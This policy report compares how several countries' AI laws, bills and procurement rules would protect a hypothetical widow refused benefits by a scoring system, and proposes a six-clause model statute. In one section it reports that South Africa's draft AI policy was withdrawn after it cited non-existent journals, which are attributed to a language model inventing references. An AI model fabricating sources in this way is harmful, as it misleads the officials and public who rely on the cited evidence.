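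The decree requires all digital services that use AI to take account of the different needs of women, children, older people, people with disabilities and "groups in a situation of special vulnerability". It does not name Indigenous people, refugees or people without papers. They can argue that they belong to the last group, but nothing requires a ministry to check how its system treats them.

### What the widow could demand in Peru

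A ministry would have to tell the widow in advance that it uses AI, and later explain in language she can understand the criteria and main factors behind its decision to refuse her. An official would need the power to overrule the score. She could send an alert through a government website or complain to the data protection authority, the cybercrime police or Indecopi, the consumer protection agency.

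The decree gives her no right to a new decision. She would have to seek one through an ordinary administrative appeal, which the explanation should help her write. The ministry must document the measures it takes against any risks it finds, in case a court or authority asks for them, but the decree does not require it to publish the impact assessment.

She might also have to prove that the score counts as AI. The decree covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. This clearly includes models that learn from data, but it may not include formulas with fixed weights, like most proxy means tests. Peru's digital government secretariat can issue binding opinions on the scope of the rules, and one stating that household targeting formulas count as AI would close this gap at almost no cost.

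### Deadlines and enforcement in Peru

The first deadline, 10 September 2026, applied to the national executive, Congress, the courts and autonomous constitutional bodies. In *Tablero digital 2026*, Montezuma (2026) lists health, education, justice, security, and economy and finance as the private sectors that had to comply by the same date. In *Habrá más control a créditos bancarios que se otorguen con IA*, Ramirez Huancayo (2026) reported that the deadline had passed for private financial firms.

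Regional governments, public universities and the social health insurer have until September 2027 to comply, and larger municipalities have until September 2028. The duties are optional for the smallest municipalities, depending on their resources. This leaves a gap in coverage in rural areas, where municipal offices collect much of the household data used for the national poverty ranking. A ministry could comply fully while relying on data from an office that has no duties under these provisions.

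Small companies also get more time to comply. Firms with annual sales of up to 1,700 tax units (about US$2.7 million) have until September 2027, and those with sales of up to 150 units (about US$240,000) have until September 2028. A small loan app may therefore have one or two years longer than a bank, even though regulators often know least about small lenders.

No enforcement case is widely known, though the first deadline passed only three months ago. The decree also gives the regulator few powers. The secretariat can demand information and send technical warnings. It reports public officials who fail to comply to the Comptroller General and refers other violations to the competent authority. The decree sets no fines of its own. Data protection breaches carry penalties under the existing data law, but the widow's data was correct. A bill published by Peru's Congreso de la República would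 make breaches of the AI law punishable under each sector's penalty rules, which suggests that its sponsors see the same weakness.

The decree also provides no extra money, so every public body has to pay for compliance from its existing budget. Data governance officers are supposed to prevent bias by checking data quality, but León Pacheco (2025) reports in *IA en el Perú*, written for the digital rights group Hiperderecho, that only 11% of ministries (about two) had one in 2025. The state's data management averaged 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 5.

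Public bodies will probably comply first with the duties that require only a document. Peru's tax authority, SUNAT, has approved a policy on the "safe, responsible and ethical" use of AI and assigned a committee to carry it out. This is a real step, but it doesn't show that anyone has tested a system. Indecopi, one of the complaint bodies, uses AI in some of its own investigations, and specialists disagree about whether the law allows this in proceedings that can end in a fine, according to *Uso de IA en procesos sancionadores* (Rosales Diaz, 2026).

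### Vietnam: compensation without proof of fault

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. The supplier classifies its own product and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology if the risk is medium or high. High-risk systems need human supervision, records of their operation, and a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements before use.

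Self-classification saves the ministry work, but it gives suppliers a reason to choose a lower category. The ministry could reduce misclassification by checking a sample of the "medium" and "low" systems used for benefits, credit and policing. Whether the widow's score is high-risk would depend on the official list of high-risk systems and on how harmful the authorities consider a wrong refusal.

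In Vietnam, if a high-risk AI system causes damage, its operator must compensate the victim even if it followed the rules, and can then try to recover the money from the supplier. The victim therefore does not have to find out who made the mistake, which helps when the software came from abroad. In the widow's case, it is unclear how this rule fits with the country's separate law on compensation by the state. She would also have to show that she was entitled to the grant, and for that she would still need to know how the score worked.

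Foreign suppliers of high-risk systems must have a contact point in Vietnam, and some also need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. These requirements would help against a foreign loan app only if the app counts as high-risk and someone notices when its supplier has no contact point.

There has been little time for enforcement. A system already running when the law took effect generally has until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. If the widow's score dates from 2025, most of the new duties do not yet apply to it.

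The law prohibits using AI to produce fake content that seriously threatens national security or public order. Some deepfakes are dangerous, but officials who decide what threatens public order can use the same rule against satire or criticism. The law does not apply to systems used solely for defence, security or cryptography, which exempts the security services.

### Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan

President Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's AI law on 17 November 2025, and it came into force in January 2026. It bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, rate them by their social behaviour or read their emotions without consent. It also bans real-time biometric identification in public places except where other laws allow it, so Parliament can widen police powers without amending the AI law. Companies must tell users when content is AI-generated, and owners of high-risk systems must manage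 the risks.

Kazakhstan's Digital Family Card could test these rules. It combines government databases to sort about 6 million families into five levels of well-being, from A to E, and officials use the result to find families who may need help. The ban on social rating probably does not cover the card, because it rates families by their circumstances rather than their conduct. The government could also argue that the card is a database with fixed criteria rather than AI.

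A family placed in the wrong category, such as the widow's, would probably get more help from Kazakhstan's 2021 administrative procedure code than from the AI law's general principle that systems should be transparent and explainable. The code normally requires officials to hear a person before making an unfavourable decision, and it allows an appeal to a higher authority and then to court.

Kyrgyzstan regulates AI through a Digital Code that also covers personal data, digital services and telecommunications. The president signed it in the summer of 2025, and it took effect in February 2026. The AI chapter concentrates on systems that could cause serious harm, whose owners must assess the risks and keep documentation. A single code suits a small administration because officials do not have to reconcile statutes with different definitions, but a wrongly refused applicant has to work out which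 part of a very long law applies to her. She could ask for the data behind her score. It is much less clear that she could demand a new decision if the data is right and the formula is wrong.

Neither country has a well-documented case of someone using these laws to overturn a benefits decision. Both laws have been in effect for less than a year, so the lack of cases shows only that they are unproven.

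### El Salvador's law for developers

El Salvador's Decree 234 of 2025 is a law to encourage AI. It created a national agency whose main job is to promote AI, and it limits developers' liability for how other people use their products. Supporters argue that a small country has to attract companies before it has much to regulate. This argument is reasonable for startups, but it does not justify leaving the state's own systems without scrutiny.

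The widow could demand nothing useful under El Salvador's Decree 234. She would have to turn to the country's 2024 data protection law, which lets people see and correct their data, but her data was already correct. CELE found in June 2026 that Decree 234 still had no implementing rules, so there was hardly anything to enforce. An index that counts countries with an AI law would still group El Salvador with Peru.

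### Brazil's two bills

Brazil's Senate passed bill PL 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. The Senate text would give the widow more protection than any of the laws in force. Systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential services and benefits would be high-risk, and the people affected would have the right to receive an explanation, challenge the decision and obtain human review. An authority using such a system would also have to assess its impact on rights. Fines could reach 50 million reais (about US$9 million) per violation, and the data protection authority would coordinate enforcement with the regulators of each sector.

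The Senate was less strict on face recognition. Its text restricts real-time biometric identification in public but allows it for purposes such as recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants. The bill would therefore regulate operations like the one at the Feira de Santana festival without ending them.

*Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reported on 5 November that the bill would also require AI developers to pay copyright holders, and that it was still in the Chamber of Deputies, nearly two years after the Senate vote. The rule on benefits decisions is pending in the same bill, which is the subject of a dispute between technology companies and publishers. If the deputies change the text, it returns to the Senate. The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027, but under the Chamber's rules, bills from the Senate do not lapse on that date.

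A separate, narrower consumer bill combines three earlier proposals. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved it on 23 June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Companies would have to make it clear when a customer is dealing with AI. Someone refused credit by an automated decision could ask for the criteria, within the limits of trade secrecy, and appeal to a person. The bill would also forbid systems that discriminate by characteristics such as race, sex or age. Customers could have their personal data deleted from AI systems, except data that belongs to the credit system.

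The bill would restore for consumers the human review that the president vetoed in 2019. It would probably not help the widow, since a tax-funded grant is not normally a consumer service. The bill has only received committee approval, so nobody can use its rights yet. A legislature that cannot agree on a general law could still pass a short one like this, but it would need a companion rule for public benefits.

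### Why India has no AI statute

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. Their seven principles include "innovation over restraint". The ministry argues that existing laws on information technology, data, consumers and crime already cover many of the risks, and that a general statute could slow a young industry and soon become outdated. It prefers to amend particular laws when it finds a gap. It also proposes a national database of AI incidents and asks organisations to set up ways for people to complain.

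The Telangana cases give this argument some support because they involved wrong records and unfair procedure. But most of India's data protection act is not yet in force. If the widow lived in Telangana, she could quote the guidelines in a letter, but a court could not order the state to follow them. She would have to rely on the constitution, administrative law and the rules of the food programme.

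India makes binding rules about AI when the government considers a harm urgent. In February 2026 it required online platforms to label synthetic images, audio and video, and shortened the time for removing unlawful content to three hours after an official order. A one-page rule made the same way could require notice and a visit before any ration card is cancelled. So far the government has made such rules for deepfakes, which embarrass politicians and celebrities as well as hurting ordinary people, but not for welfare errors, which mostly affect the poor.

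### Bills in Chile, Nigeria, Morocco and Egypt

Chile's AI bill sorts systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. CELE reported in June 2026 that Congress was still considering it. A new data protection law, due to take effect on 1 December 2026, will give Chileans a right to object to certain automated decisions. This right may help the widow sooner than the AI bill. The new data protection agency is only starting work, and its first rulings will show how much human involvement exempts a ministry's decision from this right.

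Nigeria's proposal is part of a broader bill on the digital economy and electronic government. The version before parliament in early 2026 would require yearly impact assessments for high-risk systems and allow fines of up to 10 million naira (about US$7,000) or 2% of a provider's revenue in the country. For a large foreign company, only the percentage-based fine would be serious. As in Ethiopia, the fines would not deter a ministry, so an official assessing the bill should ask what happens to a public body that ignores it.

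Morocco's government has been preparing a digital law that would include AI, and Egypt's 2025 AI strategy includes plans for legislation. It is impossible to judge whether these laws would protect anyone until their texts are settled. Kenya has an AI bill, and South Africa has worked on a draft AI policy. CELE lists at least seven AI bills in Argentina, none of which had passed.

### What Zimbabwe's charter can do

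Zimbabwe's Cabinet approved a National AI Charter in November 2026. *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (Whitehead, 2026) describes it as the framework of ethical principles behind the country's AI strategy for 2026–2030. This approach is typical, as 164 of the 215 recent AI frameworks that Adams and colleagues examined worldwide were non-binding.

A Cabinet can approve a charter far more quickly than parliament can pass a law, and can revise it when the technology changes. A finance ministry can refuse to fund projects that ignore it. An ombudsman or journalist can compare a ministry's conduct with the government's promises. The charter will already be useful if it leads ministries to list their systems and appoint someone responsible for each.

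If a Zimbabwean ministry refused the widow, she could cite the charter's principles, but she would need another law to enforce them. The country's 2021 data protection act restricts decisions based purely on automated processing, and the telecommunications regulator is responsible for enforcing it. Her complaint should therefore begin with the act and cite the charter only as support. The ministry could still argue that the official's signature meant the decision was not purely automated.

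Soft law can also work alongside binding rules. Peru's government approved an AI strategy for 2026–2030 by ministerial resolution, and Andina's *Peru* (2026) reported on 1 May that it applies to all public bodies. The strategy can set priorities and training plans because Peru's decree already contains the binding duties. Without such a decree, the easiest warning sign to spot is a charter with no named official, dates or list of systems. A government can make such a charter more useful within a year by ordering ministries to report their progress against it, even before parliament considers a bill.

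### Protection, promotion and state control

Peru's law is officially one that "promotes the use" of AI for economic and social development, but 15 of the decree's 36 articles cover risks, transparency, duties and supervision, while nine concern training, investment, open-source software and similar support. The decree also allows companies to test products in a controlled environment where regulators may relax or waive rules. Such a waiver is sensible for a crop-disease app but dangerous for a benefits system, because an error could leave families in the test without money for food.

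Peru's AI law sets detailed duties, but its regulator cannot impose fines. Vietnam's law is more useful to someone seeking compensation for damage, while El Salvador's mostly protects developers. For an applicant, a law's value depends more on whether she learns why she was refused, and whether someone must then reconsider the decision, than on how many principles the law contains. Peru's law entitles her to an explanation, and Brazil's Senate bill would entitle her to both an explanation and a reconsideration.

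Security exemptions tend to cover the systems that can do the most damage to political opponents and migrants. Peru's exemption is narrower than Vietnam's on paper, because defence and national security systems must still respect principles such as non-discrimination, proportionality and human supervision. But it removes the duties to assess a system's impact and explain its results, so outsiders have no document they can use to show that an agency broke those principles. The decree also does not define "national security". If the police can apply the term to ordinary street crime, much of the law on face recognition will no longer apply.

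Legislators can limit this exemption without revealing operations. The law could restrict it to named agencies and purposes, exclude welfare and immigration decisions, and require that a judge or an independent inspector see the impact assessment in private. If a refugee's aid depended on a database shared with the security services, the judge or inspector could then still check it.

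## Deciding what kind of AI law to write

A widow whose score puts her just above the cut-off for benefits needs to know how often the score is wrong about people like her, and she needs an official to decide her case again. A government can require both by passing a full AI statute that sorts systems by risk, as the EU has done, or a short statute that covers a few dangerous uses. It can also amend its laws on benefits, credit or policing, or publish guidelines now and legislate later.

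### Four instruments compared

The table compares these choices for a small country. The times and staff numbers are rough estimates. The costs assume US$30,000 per official a year and leave out what ministries and companies would spend on compliance.

| Instrument | Time until duties apply | Staff and yearly cost | What the widow gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full statute sorted by risk | 2–5 years | 30 people, US$900,000 | Probably an explanation and somewhere to complain |
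| Short statute for a few uses | 1–2 years | 4 people, US$120,000 | Error figures and a new decision, if it covers benefits |
| Amendments to sector laws | 4–18 months | 3 people in existing bodies, US$90,000 | A new decision, if the benefits rules change first |
| Guidelines first, law later | No duties until the law passes | 1 person, US$30,000 | Something to quote in a letter |

A full statute gives ministries and companies a single set of definitions, and it can cover uses nobody has thought of yet. It is also slow. Peru took two and a half years to go from its law to detailed duties, and Brazil's bill is still in its second chamber.

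Amending existing law is quicker than passing a new AI law because the regulator and the courts already exist. India published draft rules on labelling synthetic media in October 2025 and had binding ones by February 2026. Older powers can also be stronger than new ones. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) describes how Nigeria's consumer agency fined Meta US$220 million for breaking local data protection rules. But each ministry has to want the change. A welfare minister who prefers to keep a benefits formula secret is unlikely to propose a rule that exposes it, though a short statute can force the minister to disclose it.

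Guidelines make sense while a government is still finding out which AI systems it runs, as long as it also sets a date for passing a law.

For most small governments, it is probably best to change the benefits regulations first and then pass a short statute that binds every ministry. A full statute suits a country like Brazil, which already has several working regulators.

### The EU's risk tiers

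The EU AI Act, the usual model for a full statute, sets duties according to how dangerous a use is:

- **Unacceptable risk:** The Act bans these uses, such as systems that exploit people's poverty to manipulate them.
- **High risk:** These uses include benefits, credit scoring, hiring, policing and migration. Suppliers must manage risks, check their data, keep documentation and allow human oversight. Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's rights.
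- **Limited risk:** Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- **Minimal risk:** The Act adds almost no duties for the rest, such as spam filters.

Under the EU AI Act, using AI to decide the widow's grant would be high-risk. She could ask what part the system played in her refusal, but the Act does not require anyone to reconsider her case. She might not even get an explanation, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as AI exclude some simple statistical methods and fixed rules. A country that copies the EU definition may therefore fail to cover the formulas that decide many benefits.

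### The dispute over copying Europe

Yilma and Mutung'u, writing in allAfrica in June 2026, point out that the drafters of Africa's first data protection and cybercrime laws drew directly on European texts and rarely considered local conditions. Many of the data protection laws then went unenforced. The two scholars object that the EU's approach, though not bad in itself, suits places with mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. They want governments to begin by asking who uses AI in public services, who benefits, and who suffers when it fails.

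Many African AI policies are emerging without any check on whether they are feasible, according to an abstract from South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council for *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (2025).

Copied laws have been poorly enforced, but that doesn't prove that copying caused the failure, and Yilma and Mutung'u themselves say only "perhaps". A government that gives its regulator no budget would probably leave a home-grown law unenforced too. In Kenya, the Katiba Institute stopped the Huduma Card by using the impact assessment rule in the Data Protection Act, which follows the European model closely. The imported rule worked because an organisation could afford to sue and a judge was willing to act. A drafter should therefore ask, for each imported duty, who in the country would enforce it.

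The EU model also depends on having people to check AI systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a British government study that found 524 firms selling AI assurance services in the United Kingdom. For most of the Global South, they found fewer than 20 published independent evaluations of systems in use over ten years. They blame a lack of funding rather than ability, because auditors appear once someone requires audits and pays for them. If they are right, a government that waits until it has enough auditors before requiring any tests may never have enough.

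There are good arguments for copying a foreign AI law, despite the criticisms. Shared definitions make trade easier, since a company that sells in ten countries can prepare one set of documents. A finished text also saves drafting time, which matters to a country as small as Antigua and Barbuda, with about 100,000 people. According to the Tony Blair Institute, its government was studying the EU Act as a model in early 2025. The institute, which receives much of its money from the foundation of Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, agrees that states cannot copy and paste rules but argues that inaction is not neutral either. A copied law may be better if the real alternative is no law.

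The drafting argument is weaker than it looks because the most important part of the European text, the duties for high-risk uses, is still untested. According to the International Institute of Communications' *Responsible AI is a Strategic Imperative for Africa*, the Act came into force in August 2024 and was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. But technical standards were late, and in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for most high-risk uses, including welfare benefits, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. They also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. A country that copies these duties today cannot yet learn from Europe's experience of enforcing them.

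Even rich EU members have found the preparation hard. Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, only scheduled the main debate on its enforcement bill for 24 June 2026, less than six weeks before the original deadline. Although the bill just applies a statute that Ireland did not have to write itself, it creates an AI office, an adjudication system and criminal penalties, and amends four other laws, according to an Oireachtas digest (2026).

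### Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's AI bill, published on 19 February 2026, would apply the European model in Kenya, which has a working data protection authority but little money. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) describes the bill as borrowing heavily from the EU Act. The bill would create an AI Commissioner who could enter premises, inspect systems, demand records, investigate complaints and issue orders.

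According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), the Public Service Commission would shortlist three candidates for Commissioner, and the president would choose one with parliament's approval for a five-year term, renewable once. The president could remove the Commissioner for reasons that include incompetence if the minister for information technology recommended it, but the Commissioner would have a chance to reply first. The law firm Oraro, in its clause-by-clause comments, thinks this would protect the office from arbitrary dismissal if applied well. But "incompetence" is a vague ground, and the minister who recommends removal belongs to a government whose systems the Commissioner would have to inspect.

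The bill has the EU's four tiers but not its detailed lists. It bans systems that pose "severe threats" but does not define the term, and the minister could allow exceptions through regulations. High-risk systems are those used in critical sectors such as health, finance, farming, education, security, employment and public administration. Taken literally, this would put an app that identifies crop diseases in the same tier as a system that refuses people food aid. Oraro recommends defining each tier.

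The supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation using it would have to assess its risks and its effect on human rights before launch, and keep records for five years. They would also have to tell affected people what the system is for, how far it automates decisions and what they have done about bias. The Commissioner would keep a public register and review the assessments for government systems. These rules would cover county governments as well as national ministries.

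These duties could have helped Peris Nduta, who could not afford the premiums Kenya's health authority charged her. The bill's definition of AI is broad enough to include the authority's formula, and health care is on the high-risk list. The authority would have had to document the effect on poor households before the launch in October 2024, and the Commissioner would have had to read that document. Nduta would still have had no clear right to a new premium, because the bill leaves human review mostly to the Data Protection Act.

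Suppose each of Kenya's 47 counties runs three high-risk systems and national bodies run 100. The Commissioner would have to review 241 of those assessments, which would occupy about 11 people for a year at ten working days each. Without hiring more staff, the Commissioner would have no time left for private lenders or complaints.

The penalties caused the most controversy. Using a banned system, or a high-risk one without an assessment, could bring a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about US$39,000), two years in prison, or both. Failing to disclose information could bring a fine of up to 1 million shillings or six months in prison. Directors who knew of an offence and did nothing could also be prosecuted. Breaching the Commissioner's ethical guidelines would be a crime if it caused bias or harm, although Oraro describes the guidelines as non-binding. The maximum fine is worth fewer than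 300 average Kenyan digital loans, which would be trivial for a multinational, but the same maximum applies to a two-person startup.

The text also contains errors that seem to come from hurried copying. It requires the "user" of a system to provide human review, but defines a user to include anyone the system affects. Under a literal reading, a refused applicant would have to arrange her own review. The EU's first draft, in 2021, used "user" for the organisation that operates a system, which may explain the error. The budget clause mentions the "Data Commissioner", who heads a different office, and the penalties clause refers to the wrong section. A committee could easily fix these errors, but a defendant's lawyer could exploit any that remain.

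### The committee's rejection and the bill's defenders

The Senate's committee on information and communication technology rejected the bill instead. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reported on 16 October that the committee considered the penalties too harsh and the duties too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi finds the concern reasonable because Kenya's AI sector is mostly startups with thin margins and no compliance departments. Oraro, by contrast, had called the penalties "reasonable and proportionate".

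Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported on 4 December that the committee wants legislation to wait for a national AI policy. The committee's recommendation is not a vote of the whole Senate, so the bill has stalled but not yet failed.

A policy could settle some problems, such as how an AI Commissioner and the Data Commissioner would divide their work. But Kenya already has an AI strategy for 2025–2030, and EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) notes that the strategy described a gradual move towards regulation. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports that some people in the field found even the strategy premature and too European. If the government sets no date for the policy, critics can object every year that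 it is too soon for a law.

The bill's defenders start from gaps in existing law. Its sponsor aims to fill those in the Data Protection Act and the law on science and technology, according to *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* (Nyarangi, 2026). In *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, Francis Monyango argues that institutions should stay answerable for automated decisions on hiring, lending and insurance, so that they cannot blame the algorithm. The government itself seemed impatient in July. Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, wrote that, in the government's view, Kenya could not wait for AI to cause a crisis. However, a senior official was mainly worried about cyberattacks and about manipulated content before the next election, rather than about benefits or health premiums.

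The committee's argument about startups is a reason to reduce the penalties on them. It does not apply to ministries or counties, because having to publish an impact assessment would not drive them out of the market. The senators could have kept the register, the assessments and the disclosure duties for public bodies, dropped the prison terms, and left rules for private companies until later. Such a bill would have helped Nduta at no cost to startups.

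### South Africa's invented references

South Africa tried to write a policy before a law, the order that the Kenyan committee prefers. Its Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment, and the government published it on 10 April 2026, with comments due by 10 June. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the news site News24 then found that several academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. Language models often invent references that look genuine, and ITWeb attributes the ones in the draft to AI.

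On 26 April, 16 days after publication, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing the draft. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Cabinet's approval of the withdrawal became public on 5 June, and the official notice appeared on 12 June, two days after the deadline for public comments.

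Malatsi later admitted that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography" (Whitehead, 2026). One official could check a hundred references in two or three days. Because of the false sources, readers could no longer tell which of the draft's claims had evidence behind them, and every later argument about the draft would have begun with its bibliography. The false sources do not prove that the proposals themselves were bad.

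The restart has taken far longer than the check would have. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the new version will not be published until Cabinet approves it for comment, which is not due before March 2027. That is at least 11 months after the first draft. A two-month comment period would then end in May 2027 at the earliest, and only after that could the government finish the policy and consider a bill. Meanwhile, South Africa is missing from the World Bank's map of countries with a national AI strategy, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*.

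The delay probably makes little difference to Mtshali, the tomato seller whose grant applications kept failing the state's bank check. Even a flawless policy would have been only soft law. The 2025 judgment against the grant's automated checks, now under appeal, rests on the constitution and does not depend on an AI policy. According to *The case against a light-touch AI policy for South Africa* (van Rooyen, 2026), a University of Cape Town doctoral thesis similarly argues that AI rules should be enforceable and anchored in the constitution rather than left to voluntary principles.

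### Phased rules and outside pressure

Companies have used the pause to argue for milder rules. In October 2026 the mobile operator Vodacom and the law firm Bowmans published a policy paper proposing lighter AI rules for Africa than the EU's, as van Rooyen (2026) reported in *Vodacom pitches a lighter AI rulebook as Pretoria redraws its policy*. *AI governance in Africa must reflect the continent’s realities* (Gibson, 2026) summarises the proposal, which calls for rules to grow in stages as institutions gain capacity, and for African countries to agree on common principles, terms and risk categories so that companies can work across borders.

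Vodacom has an obvious interest in this because it sells phone services, payments and loans in several African countries, and fewer duties and uniform definitions would save it money. Bowmans advises companies on regulation. The argument for phasing still has merit, because a regulator with four employees cannot enforce forty duties, and common terms would help small regulators share their findings.

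Phasing goes wrong if the next stage depends on "capacity", which no one is obliged to provide. Peru's decree is a better model because it fixes a date for each group of organisations. Starting with binding duties for welfare offices would help refused applicants immediately without burdening Vodacom's startups, while starting with voluntary principles for everyone would not help those applicants for years.

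Countries writing AI laws face conflicting pressures from foreign governments and industry. Companies that want to sell high-risk AI in Europe will have to follow the EU Act anyway, so they may prefer a matching law at home. But in August 2025, President Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. The Tony Blair Institute describes how India told companies to get approval before launching new AI tools, then dropped the requirement after industry objected.

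A government can lower the risk of such a dispute by regulating its own offices first. A rule requiring a welfare ministry to test its scoring formula, for example, applies equally to local and foreign suppliers and keeps no product out of the country. Trade agreements can still limit a regulator's access to source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally forbids governments from demanding source code as a condition of sale, but lets regulators require it for a specific investigation. Drafters should limit the power to demand source code in the same way.

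### New York's missing audits

New York City adopted a narrow law with a clear duty, but it still failed. Since July 2023, employers there have had to obtain a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found audits on 18 of them (4.6%). They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so.

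Enforcement relied on complaints, and New York City received two in two years. Few rejected applicants know that software assessed them. In December 2025, New York State's auditors reported that the city had checked 32 companies and found one possible violation. The auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

The published audits also measure the wrong thing. They report an impact ratio, the selection rate of one group divided by that of the group selected most often. This shows whether a tool chooses groups at different rates, but not whether it chooses the right people. A benefits system could score perfectly on that measure and still do great harm:

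| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Selected | 200 | 200 |
| Entitled | 200 | 600 |
| Entitled and selected | 160 | 180 |
| Exclusion error | 20% | 70% |

Both districts have a selection rate of 20%, so the impact ratio is 1.0, the best possible result. Yet the system leaves out 420 entitled families in District B and only 40 in District A. A law for benefits systems should require audits to report the exclusion error for each group. It should also specify what happens after a bad result, because a New York employer is allowed to publish an audit with bad results and keep using the tool.

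### A minimum text

A small state could put the most useful duties into six clauses. The version below covers public bodies and leaves loan apps to the central bank or consumer agency. A drafter would have to adapt the wording to the country's constitution and administrative law.

| Clause | Draft wording | How a small office checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | This Act applies to any software, formula or score that a public body, or anyone acting for it, uses to make or help make a decision about a person's benefits, public health charges, child protection or treatment by the police. | Compare the list of systems with the government's programmes |
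| 2. Register and test | No body may use such a system until it has published an entry in the register and the system's error rates, overall and for each group in the Schedule. It must repeat the test every year. | Look for the entry, the date and the figures |
| 3. Notice | Before refusing, reducing or ending a benefit, the body must tell the person the reason, the data it used and how to object, in a language the person understands. | Ask 20 refused applicants what they received |
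| 4. Review | An official who may overrule the system must decide any objection within 15 working days, even if an official signed the first decision. Existing payments continue until then. | Count objections, late replies and changed decisions |
| 5. Consequence | If a body breaks clause 2, 3 or 4, the person, or an organisation acting for her, may have the decision set aside. The body must then decide again without the system. | Courts and tribunals apply it case by case |
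| 6. Ban | No public body may use live face recognition in public places. | Check whether the police have the software and are running it |

Clause 1 avoids the word "AI", so a ministry cannot avoid the law by calling its system a formula. It also covers decisions that an official signs. Clause 5 replaces fines, which would only move money between government accounts. A ministry that has to redo thousands of refusals by hand has a strong reason to register and test its system. But the clause depends on people finding a lawyer or organisation to act for them, so it will work less well where there is no legal aid.

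The text sets no maximum error rate. A limit of 30%, for example, would rule out even the best of the proxy means tests in the Australian study, which missed 44% of entitled families. A government with no better method might then have to stop the programme. It seems wiser to make the minister publish the error rate beside that of a lottery or the previous method, and sign a statement explaining why the system is still worth using. Parliament can add a limit once it has a few years of results.

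If parliament is slow, a welfare minister can often put clauses 3 and 4 into the regulations for a single grant. The widow could then ask for a new decision before parliament votes on the rest of the bill.

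## Setting conditions in procurement and aid

A welfare minister who cannot get a bill through parliament still decides what the ministry buys. A contract binds the supplier whether or not the country has an AI law, and it can influence a foreign company that no local regulator controls, because the company wants to be paid. The ministry can require the supplier to provide error rates, logs and a way to overrule the system, and withhold payment until it does. A development bank or foundation can attach the same conditions to a loan or grant.

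Few governments have rules for setting conditions on the AI they buy. Adams and colleagues found frameworks for fair AI procurement in only 26% of the countries in their index, or about 35 of 135.

A contract protects people less directly than a law does. A refused applicant is not a party to it, so she normally cannot enforce it, and a ministry that is content with its system may choose not to. Contracts also don't cover software that officials write themselves. Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026), the full report on the Chilean information requests of September 2025, covers 14 systems in ten public bodies. The bodies said that no outside party had taken part in seven of them, so purchasing rules would have missed half the systems.

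### Chile's Directive 44

Chile has tried both binding and voluntary rules. *When Purchasing AI, Chile’s Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples* (Kaye, 2024) describes how ChileCompra, the state purchasing agency, introduced standard tender terms for AI and data science projects in December 2022. Public bodies had to use them for about a year. In December 2023, ChileCompra revoked them, along with other templates, because a new procurement law required changes. That month it also published Directive 44, which gives similar but non-binding advice for every type of purchase.

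ChileCompra updated the directive on 12 March 2026, but it is still not binding, according to the OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026). The directive recommends legal, ethical and technical checks before a purchase, and suggests clauses on algorithm audits, data protection impact assessments and security. It also advises buyers to require suppliers to explain, in terms buyers can understand, how the system reaches its results. The OECD entry lists only the effects the government expects, such as more audits and better tender documents.

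The revoked terms are still worth copying because they were already written as contract language. They let a public body order an independent audit if an algorithm might disadvantage a group protected by anti-discrimination law. They also covered software ownership, moving data to another system, and ending the supplier's access. If the supplier handled personal data, a written contract had to state the purpose, forbid other uses, and set out how the supplier would return and delete the data.

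### A purchase from start to finish

A ministry should begin a purchase by describing the problem it wants solved rather than a product, as British government guidelines from 2020 recommend. *Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial* (Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda and colleagues, 2026) summarises those guidelines for Colombia's procurement agency. Suppose a ministry wants to replace a formula that leaves out 35% of the families entitled to a food grant. If it asks bidders to cut that share to 25%, one may offer a new model and another a fresh household survey, whereas a request for "AI-based targeting" will bring offers of AI.

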